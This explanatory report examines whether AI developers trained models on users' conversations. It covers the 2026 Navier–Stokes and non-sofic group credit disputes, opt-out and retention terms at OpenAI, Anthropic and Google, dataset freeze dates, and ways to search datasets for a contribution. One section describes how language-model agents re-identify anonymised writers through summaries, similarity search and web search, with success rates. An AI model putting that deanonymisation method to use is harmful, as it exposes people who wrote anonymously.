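# Tracing user data into AI models after opt-out and anonymisation, and proving that a model learned from specific work

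## The dispute over unpublished mathematics and the claims inside it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The text and other material used to make those adjustments are the model's training data. Most of this data comes from the public web and licensed collections, but developers also use their own users' conversations with a chatbot, their ratings of its answers, and the drafts and code they paste in. Users can often opt out, which means telling the company not to train on their content. Companies also remove names, account numbers and similar details from user data and call the result de-identified data, whether or not somebody could still recognise the person behind it.

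People who suspect that a model has learned from their work cannot easily check, because the weights contain no list of sources and the training records belong to the developer. In the late summer of 2026, several mathematicians ran into this problem with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), raise a similar question, and mathematicians study them as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

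Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, collaborated privately on blowup for most of a year. They took up a programme of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had obtained blowup by applying a carefully chosen outside force to the fluid, but only a rough one. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to obtain it with a smooth force. They worked with several AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an agent for programming and other computer work. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

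The breakthrough came on 15 August 2026, with a proof of blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, a simplified description of fluids driven by differences in density. On 22 August the pair confirmed the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. They did not publish immediately because an AI had written the proof and Buckmaster found it nearly unreadable.

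According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, and they put the new model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it in parallel, as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. Separate groups received different official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof of smoothness and others for a blowup under a smooth force. Nearly 100 agents first settled the version of the Euler question with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then shifted agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch,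 a group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a blowup under a smooth force. The Lean check took another 17 hours.

The two groups had been in contact before either released its work. On 3 September, while the agents were running, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that rumours about the pair were spreading and that they would soon post work they were confident in. He did not name a theorem. On 6 September he spoke twice with OpenAI researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck, and asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster's statement, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), he was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and "did not get an answer". The pair released their papers on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day.

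OpenAI wrote in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified "data derived from their usage" of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also pointed to differences between the proofs and recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on X after the pair's papers came out that "the approaches appear to be different".

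Buckmaster claimed less than much of the coverage suggested. He wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know what the model had done or whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and was accusing nobody. The word "forced" alarmed him because almost nobody else he knew of was attacking the prize problem through a smooth outside force, and he did not think a model would arrive at that route within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI's account offers another explanation, since the company says it assigned every official version of the problem to some group of agents. The page title of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, read "researcher says OpenAI scraped Codex session", which Buckmaster had not said. A few days later, Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, correctly reported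 that there was no evidence that the private work had trained the model.

Two other matters have been mixed up with the data question. One is credit for published work. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) noticed that the first version of OpenAI's paper cited nothing by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that OpenAI replaced it on the evening of 8 September with a version one page longer. A missing citation is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show whether drafts in Codex entered training. The other matter is the rumours, where the facts are less in dispute. OpenAI says that rumours, which it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge, prompted the whole effort. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough for a company to spend millions of dollars to get there first. If so, the pair's work affected OpenAI's result through the rumours, and would have done so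 even if they had never used Codex.

### Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Dresden University of Technology, had put a similar question to OpenAI some weeks earlier. On 1 August the company had announced ten mathematical results, which its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits to an internal version of its model Astra. One of them was the construction of a non-sofic group. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For some 27 years nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed.

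The proof built on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom and a Dresden colleague had also spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT, so Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". The CyberSec Guru's article *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's one-sentence reply: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

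Thom did not publicly contest this until he read OpenAI's statement on Navier–Stokes, which distinguished looking at a user's data from training on de-identified data and admitted uncertainty about the training. Thom had made the same distinction in his email. He now thinks Sellke's sentence can only have covered direct access, and he has called it misleading and "plainly dishonest". Dishonesty is harder to establish than misleading wording, because a researcher could have given that reply in good faith after checking the training records, or after understanding the question to be about access. Sellke did not say what the reply was based on, and Thom wants OpenAI to disclose it.

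Thom has not claimed to have proof. He also disclosed that he switched off training on his conversations on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. This complicates his case because the setting was on for at least part of the period he asks about. By 10 September OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). It gave no immediate comment to The Verge, whose report is summarised in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026). The summary also reports Thom's objection to the word "de-identified". Removing a name from a mathematical conversation leaves the idea in place, which is what he cares about.

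### How a model learns, and how it looks things up

The dispute over Sellke's sentence depends on a technical distinction, which is easier to see from how developers build a model. OpenAI (2025) describes its own process as collecting data, filtering it, pretraining and post-training the model, and then deploying it.

Pretraining is the longest stage of training. The training program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, the program computes a loss of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program averages this loss over a batch of many passages to get L, then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces L, so that w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Each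 passage therefore slightly changes a great many weights, on top of the changes from everything else in the data.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times instead of imitating a fixed text. Something scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. A proof checker such as Lean can score attempts in mathematics. For open-ended answers, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings.

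User data could enter at any of these stages and in several forms. A developer might train a model to predict the text of a conversation, keep only the user's question and have another model write the answer, use a thumbs-up to train a reward model, or turn a user's research problem into a reinforcement learning task. OpenAI's phrase "data derived from their usage" is broad enough to cover all of these. Willison reasonably complains that AI companies say they use data to improve model performance without explaining what that means.

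Looking something up is a different process from training. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, but its context changes from one session to the next. The context is the text supplied for the task, including the user's question, attached files, search results and, in some products, notes saved from earlier chats. A model can use a document in its context almost word for word without changing its weights, though the session's log may record that it did. A document used in training alters the weights, perhaps imperceptibly, and the logs of later sessions will not record that. OpenAI's agents might therefore have spent all 88 hours without opening a single user's file and still have run on weights that such files had helped to shape. The statement "The model did not look up user data" did not answer Buckmaster's question about training.

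### Four claims that need different evidence

When people say that OpenAI's model "used" the mathematicians' work, they may mean any of four things: the model could read the work while answering (access), the work was in its training data (inclusion), the work changed what the model could do (influence), or the result would not have come about without the work (dependence). A model can have access to work that was not in its training data, work in the training data may have no noticeable influence, and a person's data can influence a model without the particular proof in question depending on it.

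Establishing what the agents had access to requires logs of the prompts, the files and web pages that entered the context, the tools the agents called, and the permissions under which they ran. OpenAI's denial is most definite about access, and part of it can be checked from the dates. The pair's papers came out on 7 September, two days after the agents had their proof, so the agents cannot have found those papers in a stored copy of the internet. The dates don't show whether the agents saw unpublished drafts in Codex, so that part of the denial depends on OpenAI's word. The company says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would reveal what its researchers told the agents but not everything the agents read. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University wants mathematicians to demand more: which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave, and when.

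Woit's request is difficult to meet for training data. To settle inclusion, OpenAI would need data lineage, a record of where each item came from, how the company changed it and which training runs used it. It would also need the terms that applied to the account, since Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Only thirteen days separate the breakthrough of 15 August from the start of training on 28 August, which leaves little time for a company to collect, filter and use the decisive draft. But data could still have been added after 28 August, because training was still under way when the agents started, and OpenAI moved them to a further trained version during the effort. Older drafts had had most of a year to enter a dataset. Thom's case concerns a different model and different months, so an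 answer for one would not settle the other. De-identification may also be part of the reason OpenAI "cannot rule out" inclusion, because it removes the labels that would let staff search for a person's data.

Even if the records showed that a conversation was in the training data, its influence would still be unknown, because it might be one item among many millions. Measuring that influence means comparing the model with the same model trained without the conversation. Nobody outside the company can do this, and for a large model even the developer would need a great deal of computation to do it exactly. The kind of influence also matters. A year of expert sessions on fluid equations could make a model a little better at fluid equations in general, or it could teach the model one unpublished trick. OpenAI's phrase "helped improve our models" could describe either, but normally only the trick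 would give a mathematician a claim to credit.

Dependence is the strongest claim and the hardest to support, because public work may be enough to explain the result. Scientific American reports that the approach behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof goes back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers any model could have trained on. For the non-sofic group, it traced the key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, the second of which Thom co-wrote. Thom replies that most specialists thought methods from quantum games more promising, so the model's choice of his route still needs explaining. It may, although a system that can try many routes with little effort has less reason than a person to start with the most popular one. Differences between proofs don't rule out dependence, because an idea from a draft can help someone prove a different theorem. Useful evidence would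 come from a second attempt by a model trained without the conversations, or from the agents' own working. In the Navier–Stokes case that working runs to 2.7 million messages, and a reader might find when an idea first appeared in them, though not always where it came from.

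## Checking whether a conversation could have entered training

Inclusion is the easiest of the four claims to test, and some allegations fail here before anyone examines the model. The test starts with which account and product the person used, what the training settings were, and when the conversations took place. With these facts and the developer's terms for those dates, an investigator can determine whether the terms allowed the company to train on a conversation, but not whether it did, since a company may train on only part of what its terms allow.

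### Accounts and products

On personal ChatGPT plans (Free, Plus and Pro), the setting that allows training on conversations, "Improve the model for everyone", is on until the user turns it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. For company and university workspaces and the API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model), OpenAI trains on content only if the customer opts in, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

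The terms that apply to Codex depend on the account the user signs in with, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. If a mathematician pastes a draft into Codex from a personal Plus subscription, the draft is available for training unless the training setting is off, but one pasted from a university workspace normally isn't. Wu, in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise*, could not tell which of these cases applied to Buckmaster, although Buckmaster had paid OpenAI out of research funds.

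Anthropic has a similar setting on its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code when used through those plans). Until autumn 2025, the company trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* dates the change to 25 September 2025. Anthropic first announced 28 September and then moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. For a chat from that fortnight, a claimant would therefore need to know which date the company applied. An older chat can also come under the newer terms if the user resumes it, because Anthropic counts resumed chats and may use the whole conversation.

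According to Google's help pages, its setting is called Keep Activity and is on by default for adults. On a work or school account, the administrator controls the setting, and other terms may apply. The Gemini API has additional terms.

| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Trains on content unless the user opts out | Trains on chats and coding sessions while the training setting is on | Trains on chats while Keep Activity is on |
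| Business | No training by default | Outside the consumer training terms | Separate Workspace terms; administrator controls the setting |
| Academic | No training by default in Edu, Teachers and Academic Researchers workspaces | Claude for Education is outside the consumer training terms | School accounts: as for business accounts |
| API | No training by default; customers can opt in | Outside the consumer training terms | Separate Gemini API terms |

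The academic row applies only to academic workspaces, so a professor's personal subscription counts as a personal account. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering free workspaces to researchers at selected institutions, and Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that data from them "won't be used to train models". OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* adds "by default", so a workspace may be able to opt in. Anything a researcher typed into a personal account before joining stays under the personal terms.

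A company may still keep data that it excludes from training. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, quoted by Wu, logs for detecting API abuse may contain prompts and responses and are kept for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI does not log inputs or outputs for customers with a zero data retention agreement. Where logs exist, they matter for a claim about access, even if the terms exclude training.

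### How far an opt-out reaches

An opt-out applies to future training, and the companies differ on whether it also covers older conversations. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that after an opt-out "new conversations will not be used to train our models", but it makes no such promise there about earlier ones. Google's wording likewise covers "future chats". Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that after an opt-out the company will use neither previous nor new chats for future training, but that the data will remain in "training runs that are already in progress" and in models it has already trained.

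None of the three promises to change a finished model when a user opts out. Under OpenAI's terms, Thom's 29 June opt-out would protect only conversations started afterwards, so earlier ones could still have gone into a training dataset.

Deleting the conversation may not help either. Under its *US privacy policy*, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, except for data that has "already been de-identified and disassociated from your account". Deleting a chat may therefore remove the copy linked to the user's account but leave a de-identified one. It would be better to export the conversations first, because the export is evidence of what the user wrote. Personal ChatGPT users can do this from their settings.

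Anthropic keeps chats in its training pipelines in de-identified form for up to five years. To keep its promise about previous chats and withdraw one person's chats from later training, it must either keep some link between the de-identified copy and the account or check the account's setting each time it assembles a dataset. Anthropic doesn't explain on that page which it does. If it keeps a link, its staff could also use that link to tell a user whether a particular conversation went into a dataset.

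People can also turn off the wrong setting, so a claimant who says training was off needs to specify which setting they changed. Codex has a separate "Include environments" setting, which controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's working environment. Neither the ChatGPT setting nor an opt-out through OpenAI's privacy portal changes it. Voice conversations also have their own control. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only to the browser in which they made it.

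### Exceptions to the opt-out

Feedback is the exception that an ordinary user is most likely to trigger. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". Anthropic also stores the whole conversation, for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and training is among the uses it lists in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Google's rule reaches beyond the conversation in question. When Keep Activity is off and the user sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, with any files in them, and keeps what its reviewers have read for up to three years, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. One click at the end of a long session on a proof could therefore release the proof. (How a rating then changes a model is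 the subject of a later section.)

Safety review is another exception. On its help page, Anthropic says it may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of rule-breaking, including by "training models for use by our Safeguards team". Its privacy policy is broader, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. There, Anthropic says it will use flagged conversations for "model improvement" despite an opt-out, for purposes that include advancing AI safety research. Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven.

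OpenAI has a comparable exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity. It may use content from Trusted Access sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even when the user's training setting is off. A conversation about fluid equations is unlikely to fall under either company's exception, but one about cryptography might.

Human review creates copies of chats that the user can't delete. Google disconnects a sample of chats from users' accounts and sends them to reviewers, who judge the answers and suggest better ones. It uses those suggestions to improve its models, so a user's idea could enter training in words the user never wrote. Google warns that deleting one's activity doesn't delete the reviewed chats, which it keeps for up to three years. At OpenAI, authorised staff and contractors may read chats to improve models unless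 the user has opted out. OpenAI states that it logs all access to user content, so it should be able to tell whether a person opened a particular mathematician's chats, but the logs might not record an automated process that copied chats into a dataset.

Temporary chats are the safest of the ordinary options, as long as they stay temporary. OpenAI doesn't train on them and may keep a copy for up to 30 days, but a temporary chat becomes a regular one if the user saves it. Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them. Anthropic doesn't use its version, incognito chats, to improve Claude even when the training setting is on. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a file that the user saved separately from it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless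 the user copies it into the conversation.

Google makes another, less clear exception. Its activity settings "don't control processing of your chats to create anonymized data to improve Google services". Elsewhere in the notice, Google promises not to use new chats to improve its AI models if Keep Activity is off and the user sends no feedback, so the anonymised data may serve some other purpose, but Google doesn't say what.

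Some copies of conversations are kept for legal reasons unrelated to training. A court order in the New York Times' lawsuit required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI wrote in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), updated that October, that it still held some user data from April to September 2025 and could use it only to meet legal obligations. Such a copy might help show what a deleted conversation contained.

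### The dataset freeze

A conversation reaches a model some time after it takes place, because the company first has to collect and prepare it. OpenAI says it separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before using them. It also removes duplicates and masks personal details in its training data. The date on which the company fixes a dataset's contents for a particular training run is the dataset's freeze date, and anything that arrives later can only go into another dataset.

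A conversation can be in the dataset only if c + d ≤ F, where c is the date of the conversation, d is the time the company needs to prepare it, and F is the freeze date. An outsider usually doesn't know d, but if c is later than F, the conversation cannot be in the dataset, whatever the value of d or the user's settings.

However, developers use different datasets for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and may train a released model further and ship the new checkpoint under the same name. The relevant F is the latest freeze date among all the datasets used to train the checkpoint in question, including the ratings used to train any reward model. The advertised "knowledge cutoff" is a poor substitute because it describes how recent the model's general information is, and user data for post-training may be months newer.

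With F defined in this way, the exclusion also covers indirect routes. If another model wrote synthetic data for the dataset, it did so before the freeze, so the data can't contain anything learned from a conversation that happened later. This argument doesn't work for conversations that took place before the freeze but that the company left out because of an opt-out, since an earlier model could have learned from them and passed something on through its synthetic data.

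### An opt-out between two freezes

Suppose a company freezes one dataset on 1 April and another on 1 July, trains a model on each, and needs two weeks to prepare a conversation for training. A user with a personal account discusses a problem with the chatbot on 1 March, 5 May and 10 June, and opts out on 20 May. The table shows which conversations could have entered the April dataset, and which could have entered the July dataset under each company's wording.

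| Conversation | April dataset | July dataset, OpenAI's wording | July dataset, Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Possible | Possible | Excluded by the terms |
| 5 May | Impossible | Possible | Excluded by the terms |
| 10 June | Impossible | Excluded by the terms | Excluded by the terms |

The March conversation could be in the April dataset, and the opt-out in May doesn't remove it from the model trained on that dataset. Under OpenAI's wording, it could also be in the July dataset, because the opt-out covers only new conversations. Anthropic's wording keeps both the March and May conversations out of the July dataset, since training on that dataset starts after the opt-out. Google's terms give the same result as OpenAI's if the user only turns off Keep Activity. If the user also deletes the saved activity, only chats that human reviewers had already taken would remain.

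"Impossible" is a stronger finding than "excluded by the terms". The May conversation can't be in the April dataset because it had not happened yet. The terms exclude the June conversation from the July dataset, but it could still be there if the company broke them or an exception applied. If the user had given the June answer a thumbs up, for example, either company could have put the whole conversation into the July dataset. The two weeks of preparation matter only for conversations shortly before the freeze, such as one on 25 March, which would miss the April dataset.

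### What developers leave out

The calculation needs freeze dates, and developers rarely publish them. California's AB 2013, a training data transparency law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to state the period in which they collected their data and the dates they first used the datasets (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018, is still collecting it, and first used its datasets in 2021. Those dates cover all its systems together, so they can't exclude any conversation with ChatGPT, which opened to the public in late 2022. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets in its disclosure, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

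Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary requires them to disclose whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their services. Compliance has been uneven. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared the template with what OpenAI and Google published alongside GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025, and found nothing close to the required detail. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the summaries, gave DeepSeek, Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4 grades of D+ or lower.

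Privacy policies have similar gaps. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. They also checked each company's policies for eight possible sources of training data, such as uploaded documents, user feedback and licensed data. They found no clear answer in 22 of the 48 cases, including all eight for Amazon. The coding involved some judgement, since their text lists OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files but their table marks that entry as unspecified.

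The companies were no clearer about de-identification. Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal detail from chats before training. Amazon, Google and Meta did not state whether they de-identified personal data for training. King and colleagues also had to piece the practices together from several places, using six documents for OpenAI alone.

The policies have since changed, which complicates claims about older conversations. In May 2025, King and colleagues found no clear answer on whether OpenAI trained on user feedback. The version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* dated 13 March 2026 still had no passage on feedback from people who had opted out. The current version has one, but it doesn't establish when the practice began. Someone who opted out in 2025 and rated an answer that year would have to ask OpenAI what it did with such ratings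 then.

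## Finding a contribution after anonymisation

If the terms and dates don't rule out that a conversation was used in training, the claimant can ask the developer to look for it. The developer may answer that it cannot know because it anonymised the data. Whether that is a good answer depends on which details the developer removed from its copy of the conversation and whether it still has that copy.

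### What each step removes

Suppose a mathematician, Anna Berg, pastes an unpublished lemma into a chatbot together with her name, her university and a colleague's email address. The company stores the chat with her account number and the time she sent it. It can de-identify the chat in several ways, or a combination of them.

Masking programs search the text itself for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details and replace them with placeholders. After that, nobody can find the chat by searching for "Anna Berg". The programs can miss a nickname or an indirect description ("the only person in Graz who works on vortex sheets"), and in mathematics they can remove too much, because so many equations and theorems are named after people.

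The company can also drop the account key, the number that ties the chat to Berg's account. It then can't use her account to find her chats in the dataset, or tell that two chats came from the same person.

Replacing the account number with a code, which European law calls pseudonymisation, gives less protection. All of Berg's chats carry the same code, so they can still be linked to each other, and anyone who holds the table matching codes to accounts can trace them to Berg's account. If the company destroys the table, it loses the link to the account, but a year of chats under one code still reveals far more about a person than a single chat does.

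The company samples its chats by copying only a random part of them into the dataset, so nobody can be sure that a given chat is there. If it keeps one chat in a hundred, a person with 200 chats has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, that at least one of them is included. Sampling therefore protects an occasional visitor much better than a researcher who uses the chatbot every day.

Grouping replaces exact values with broader ones, such as a month instead of a day. This hides a person's routine, but it can also make the evidence inconclusive, because a chat dated only "March" could be from before or after a freeze date in the middle of that month. A company can take grouping further and keep only counts, such as the number of users who asked about fluid equations. This removes the lemma, but a model can't learn a lemma from a count. Any dataset from which a model could learn Berg's lemma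 must contain it in some form, and masking, dropping keys, coding and sampling all leave it unchanged.

An investigator can therefore trace a contribution by person, starting from an account and looking for its records, or by content, starting from a text and looking for matches. De-identification obstructs a search by person but hardly affects a search by content. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI describes scrubbing personal details and passwords from the 20 million ChatGPT conversations the newspaper demanded. It also says it offered the newspaper targeted searches for chats that might include text from its articles. These searches by content don't require users' names.

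### From the text back to the person

Finding a person's records is harder without account keys, but often still possible, because the remaining details can identify them. Early studies showed this with structured data. Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of postcode, birth date and gender was unique for 87% of the US population, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles.

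In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same with ordinary writing. They report recall, the share of people with a findable match whom the attack correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right.

Their experiment closest to Berg's case used 125 interviews in which an AI system asked scientists how they use AI in their work. Anthropic had published the transcripts, partly redacted. Another researcher, Li, had already identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching their project descriptions to published papers. Lermen and colleagues took the 33 scientists who had talked about past research and gave a profile of each to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The team judged 9 of the 11 names correct, but it had to check them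 by hand and could not be certain. An unpublished lemma would have no paper to match until its author published it, and that paper would then point to the person behind the chat.

In the other experiments, the correct identities were known. The team collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. A larger test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account's posts, a similarity search picked the 100 closest candidates, and further models chose among them and assigned a confidence level. At 99% precision, this found 45.1% of the accounts, compared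 with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, the attack found, at 90% precision, 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both halves of their writing and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A mathematician with months of chats under one code is like the second group.

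These figures probably overstate what would happen with an ordinary dataset. People who link their accounts publicly may be less careful about what they reveal, and every LinkedIn profile in the large test had a match to find. Lermen and colleagues show how much the second point matters with a formula for precision:

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a match. Among those people, T is the rate of correct guesses and M is the rate of wrong guesses. F is how often the attack names somebody when there is no match. Suppose T = 50% and M = F = 2%. If everybody has a match, precision is 96%. If only one person in a hundred does, precision falls to 20%, so four out of five names are wrong. An attacker can compensate by guessing less often. The team estimates that with one match per 10,000 people, its attack could identify about 9% of the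 people who have a match at 90% precision.

Other results are mixed. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, in which the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. They also cite Xin and colleagues, who found that commercial tools for removing personal details from medical records and chatbot conversations left enough meaning to reveal sensitive facts. Writing style can also identify people. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined measurements of style with a language model's judgement to attribute news articles to their authors with high accuracy. As a defence, they had the text rewritten to make its author harder to recognise while keeping its meaning. This helps someone who wants to stay hidden, but not Berg, whose complaint is about the meaning that the rewriting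 preserves.

### Searching a kept dataset for the text

Berg doesn't need any of these attacks to find her own lemma, because she already knows it is hers. She can give the developer the text from her exported chats to search for. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, a set of replies to the German data protection authority, the privacy consultant Ted calls keyword search of large datasets "a solved problem". Ted regards this search as the minimum a developer should do when people ask where their data appears in the training data, but accepts that it would miss some of their data.

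The strictest kind of search uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The developer computes a hash for every paragraph in the dataset and compares them with the hashes of Berg's paragraphs. False matches are practically impossible, and Berg could send the hashes without disclosing the draft. But masking one name changes a paragraph's hash, so the developer would first have to run Berg's text through the same masking program and standardise spacing and capital letters in both copies.

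Comparing overlapping word sequences can still find a match after small edits. Suppose Berg wrote "the vortex sheet folds before the pressure can respond", and the dataset has "the vortex sheet folds long before the pressure can respond". Berg's sentence contains seven three-word sequences, starting with "the vortex sheet", "vortex sheet folds" and "sheet folds before". Five of them also occur in the dataset's version, and the added word "long" breaks up the other two. The overlap score is the fraction of Berg's sequences that occur in the dataset's version, so 5/7, or 71%. The hashes of the two sentences would not match. If the dataset instead had "the pressure reacts too late to stop the sheet of vorticity from folding", the overlap score would be zero, even though the idea is the same.

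Dividing by the length of Berg's text makes sense because her lemma may be a small part of a long chat. In practice an investigator would use sequences longer than three words, since phrases like "it follows that" are common in mathematical texts.

Embedding search finds passages by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the passages are unrelated. A paraphrase usually scores high, and so does a translation if the embedding model handles both languages.

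But other people's chats about the same problem also score high. Lermen and colleagues ran into this weakness when they searched for people. In one Reddit test, the right candidate was among the 15 closest for about 80% of queries, but similarity alone couldn't reliably pick it out. In the LinkedIn test, similarity alone found 4.4% of accounts at 99% precision, compared with 45.1% after language models compared the candidates. Embedding search is therefore good for making a shortlist, which someone who understands the lemma must then read.

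| Search | Names masked | Paraphrase | Translation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Fails unless the claimant's text gets the same masking | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Word sequences | Score drops a little | Score falls towards zero | Fails, except on formulas | Fails unless the summary quotes |
| Embedding | Little change | Usually works | Works if the model handles both languages | May find the topic and miss the idea |

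Mathematicians have a small advantage because an unusual formula or constant often survives paraphrase and translation intact, and searching for it alone may find the chat. Summaries are the hardest to trace, because a sentence like "The user tried a smooth force for blowup" could describe several people's work, and finding it wouldn't show whose work it came from.

The developer should also report which dataset a match came from. If Berg had posted the lemma on her website as well, finding it in a dataset of web pages would not show whether her chats were used. The developer should therefore search the datasets made from user data separately.

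### When a developer really cannot know

A company that says "the data is anonymised, so we cannot know" is sometimes right that it cannot know, but anonymisation is rarely the reason. If the company deleted the dataset after training, it can only test the model itself. If another model rewrote the chats and the company kept only the rewritten versions, a search may find something close to the lemma without showing which chat it came from. If the company kept the chats but didn't log which training runs used them, a search can show that the lemma was in storage, but not that a particular model trained on it.

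All three depend on what the company kept and recorded, which it can disclose without identifying anybody. If it still has the masked chats and the claimant has the text, it can search the chats for that text. A company that hasn't searched should say so rather than say it cannot know.

A company may also mean that it has promised not to re-identify the data. California's privacy law lets a business treat data as de-identified only if it publicly commits not to try. A search for Berg's lemma could arguably break that promise, since a match would link a record to her. But she has asked for the search, and the company could tell her only whether the text was present and in which dataset, so that nobody learns anything about other users.

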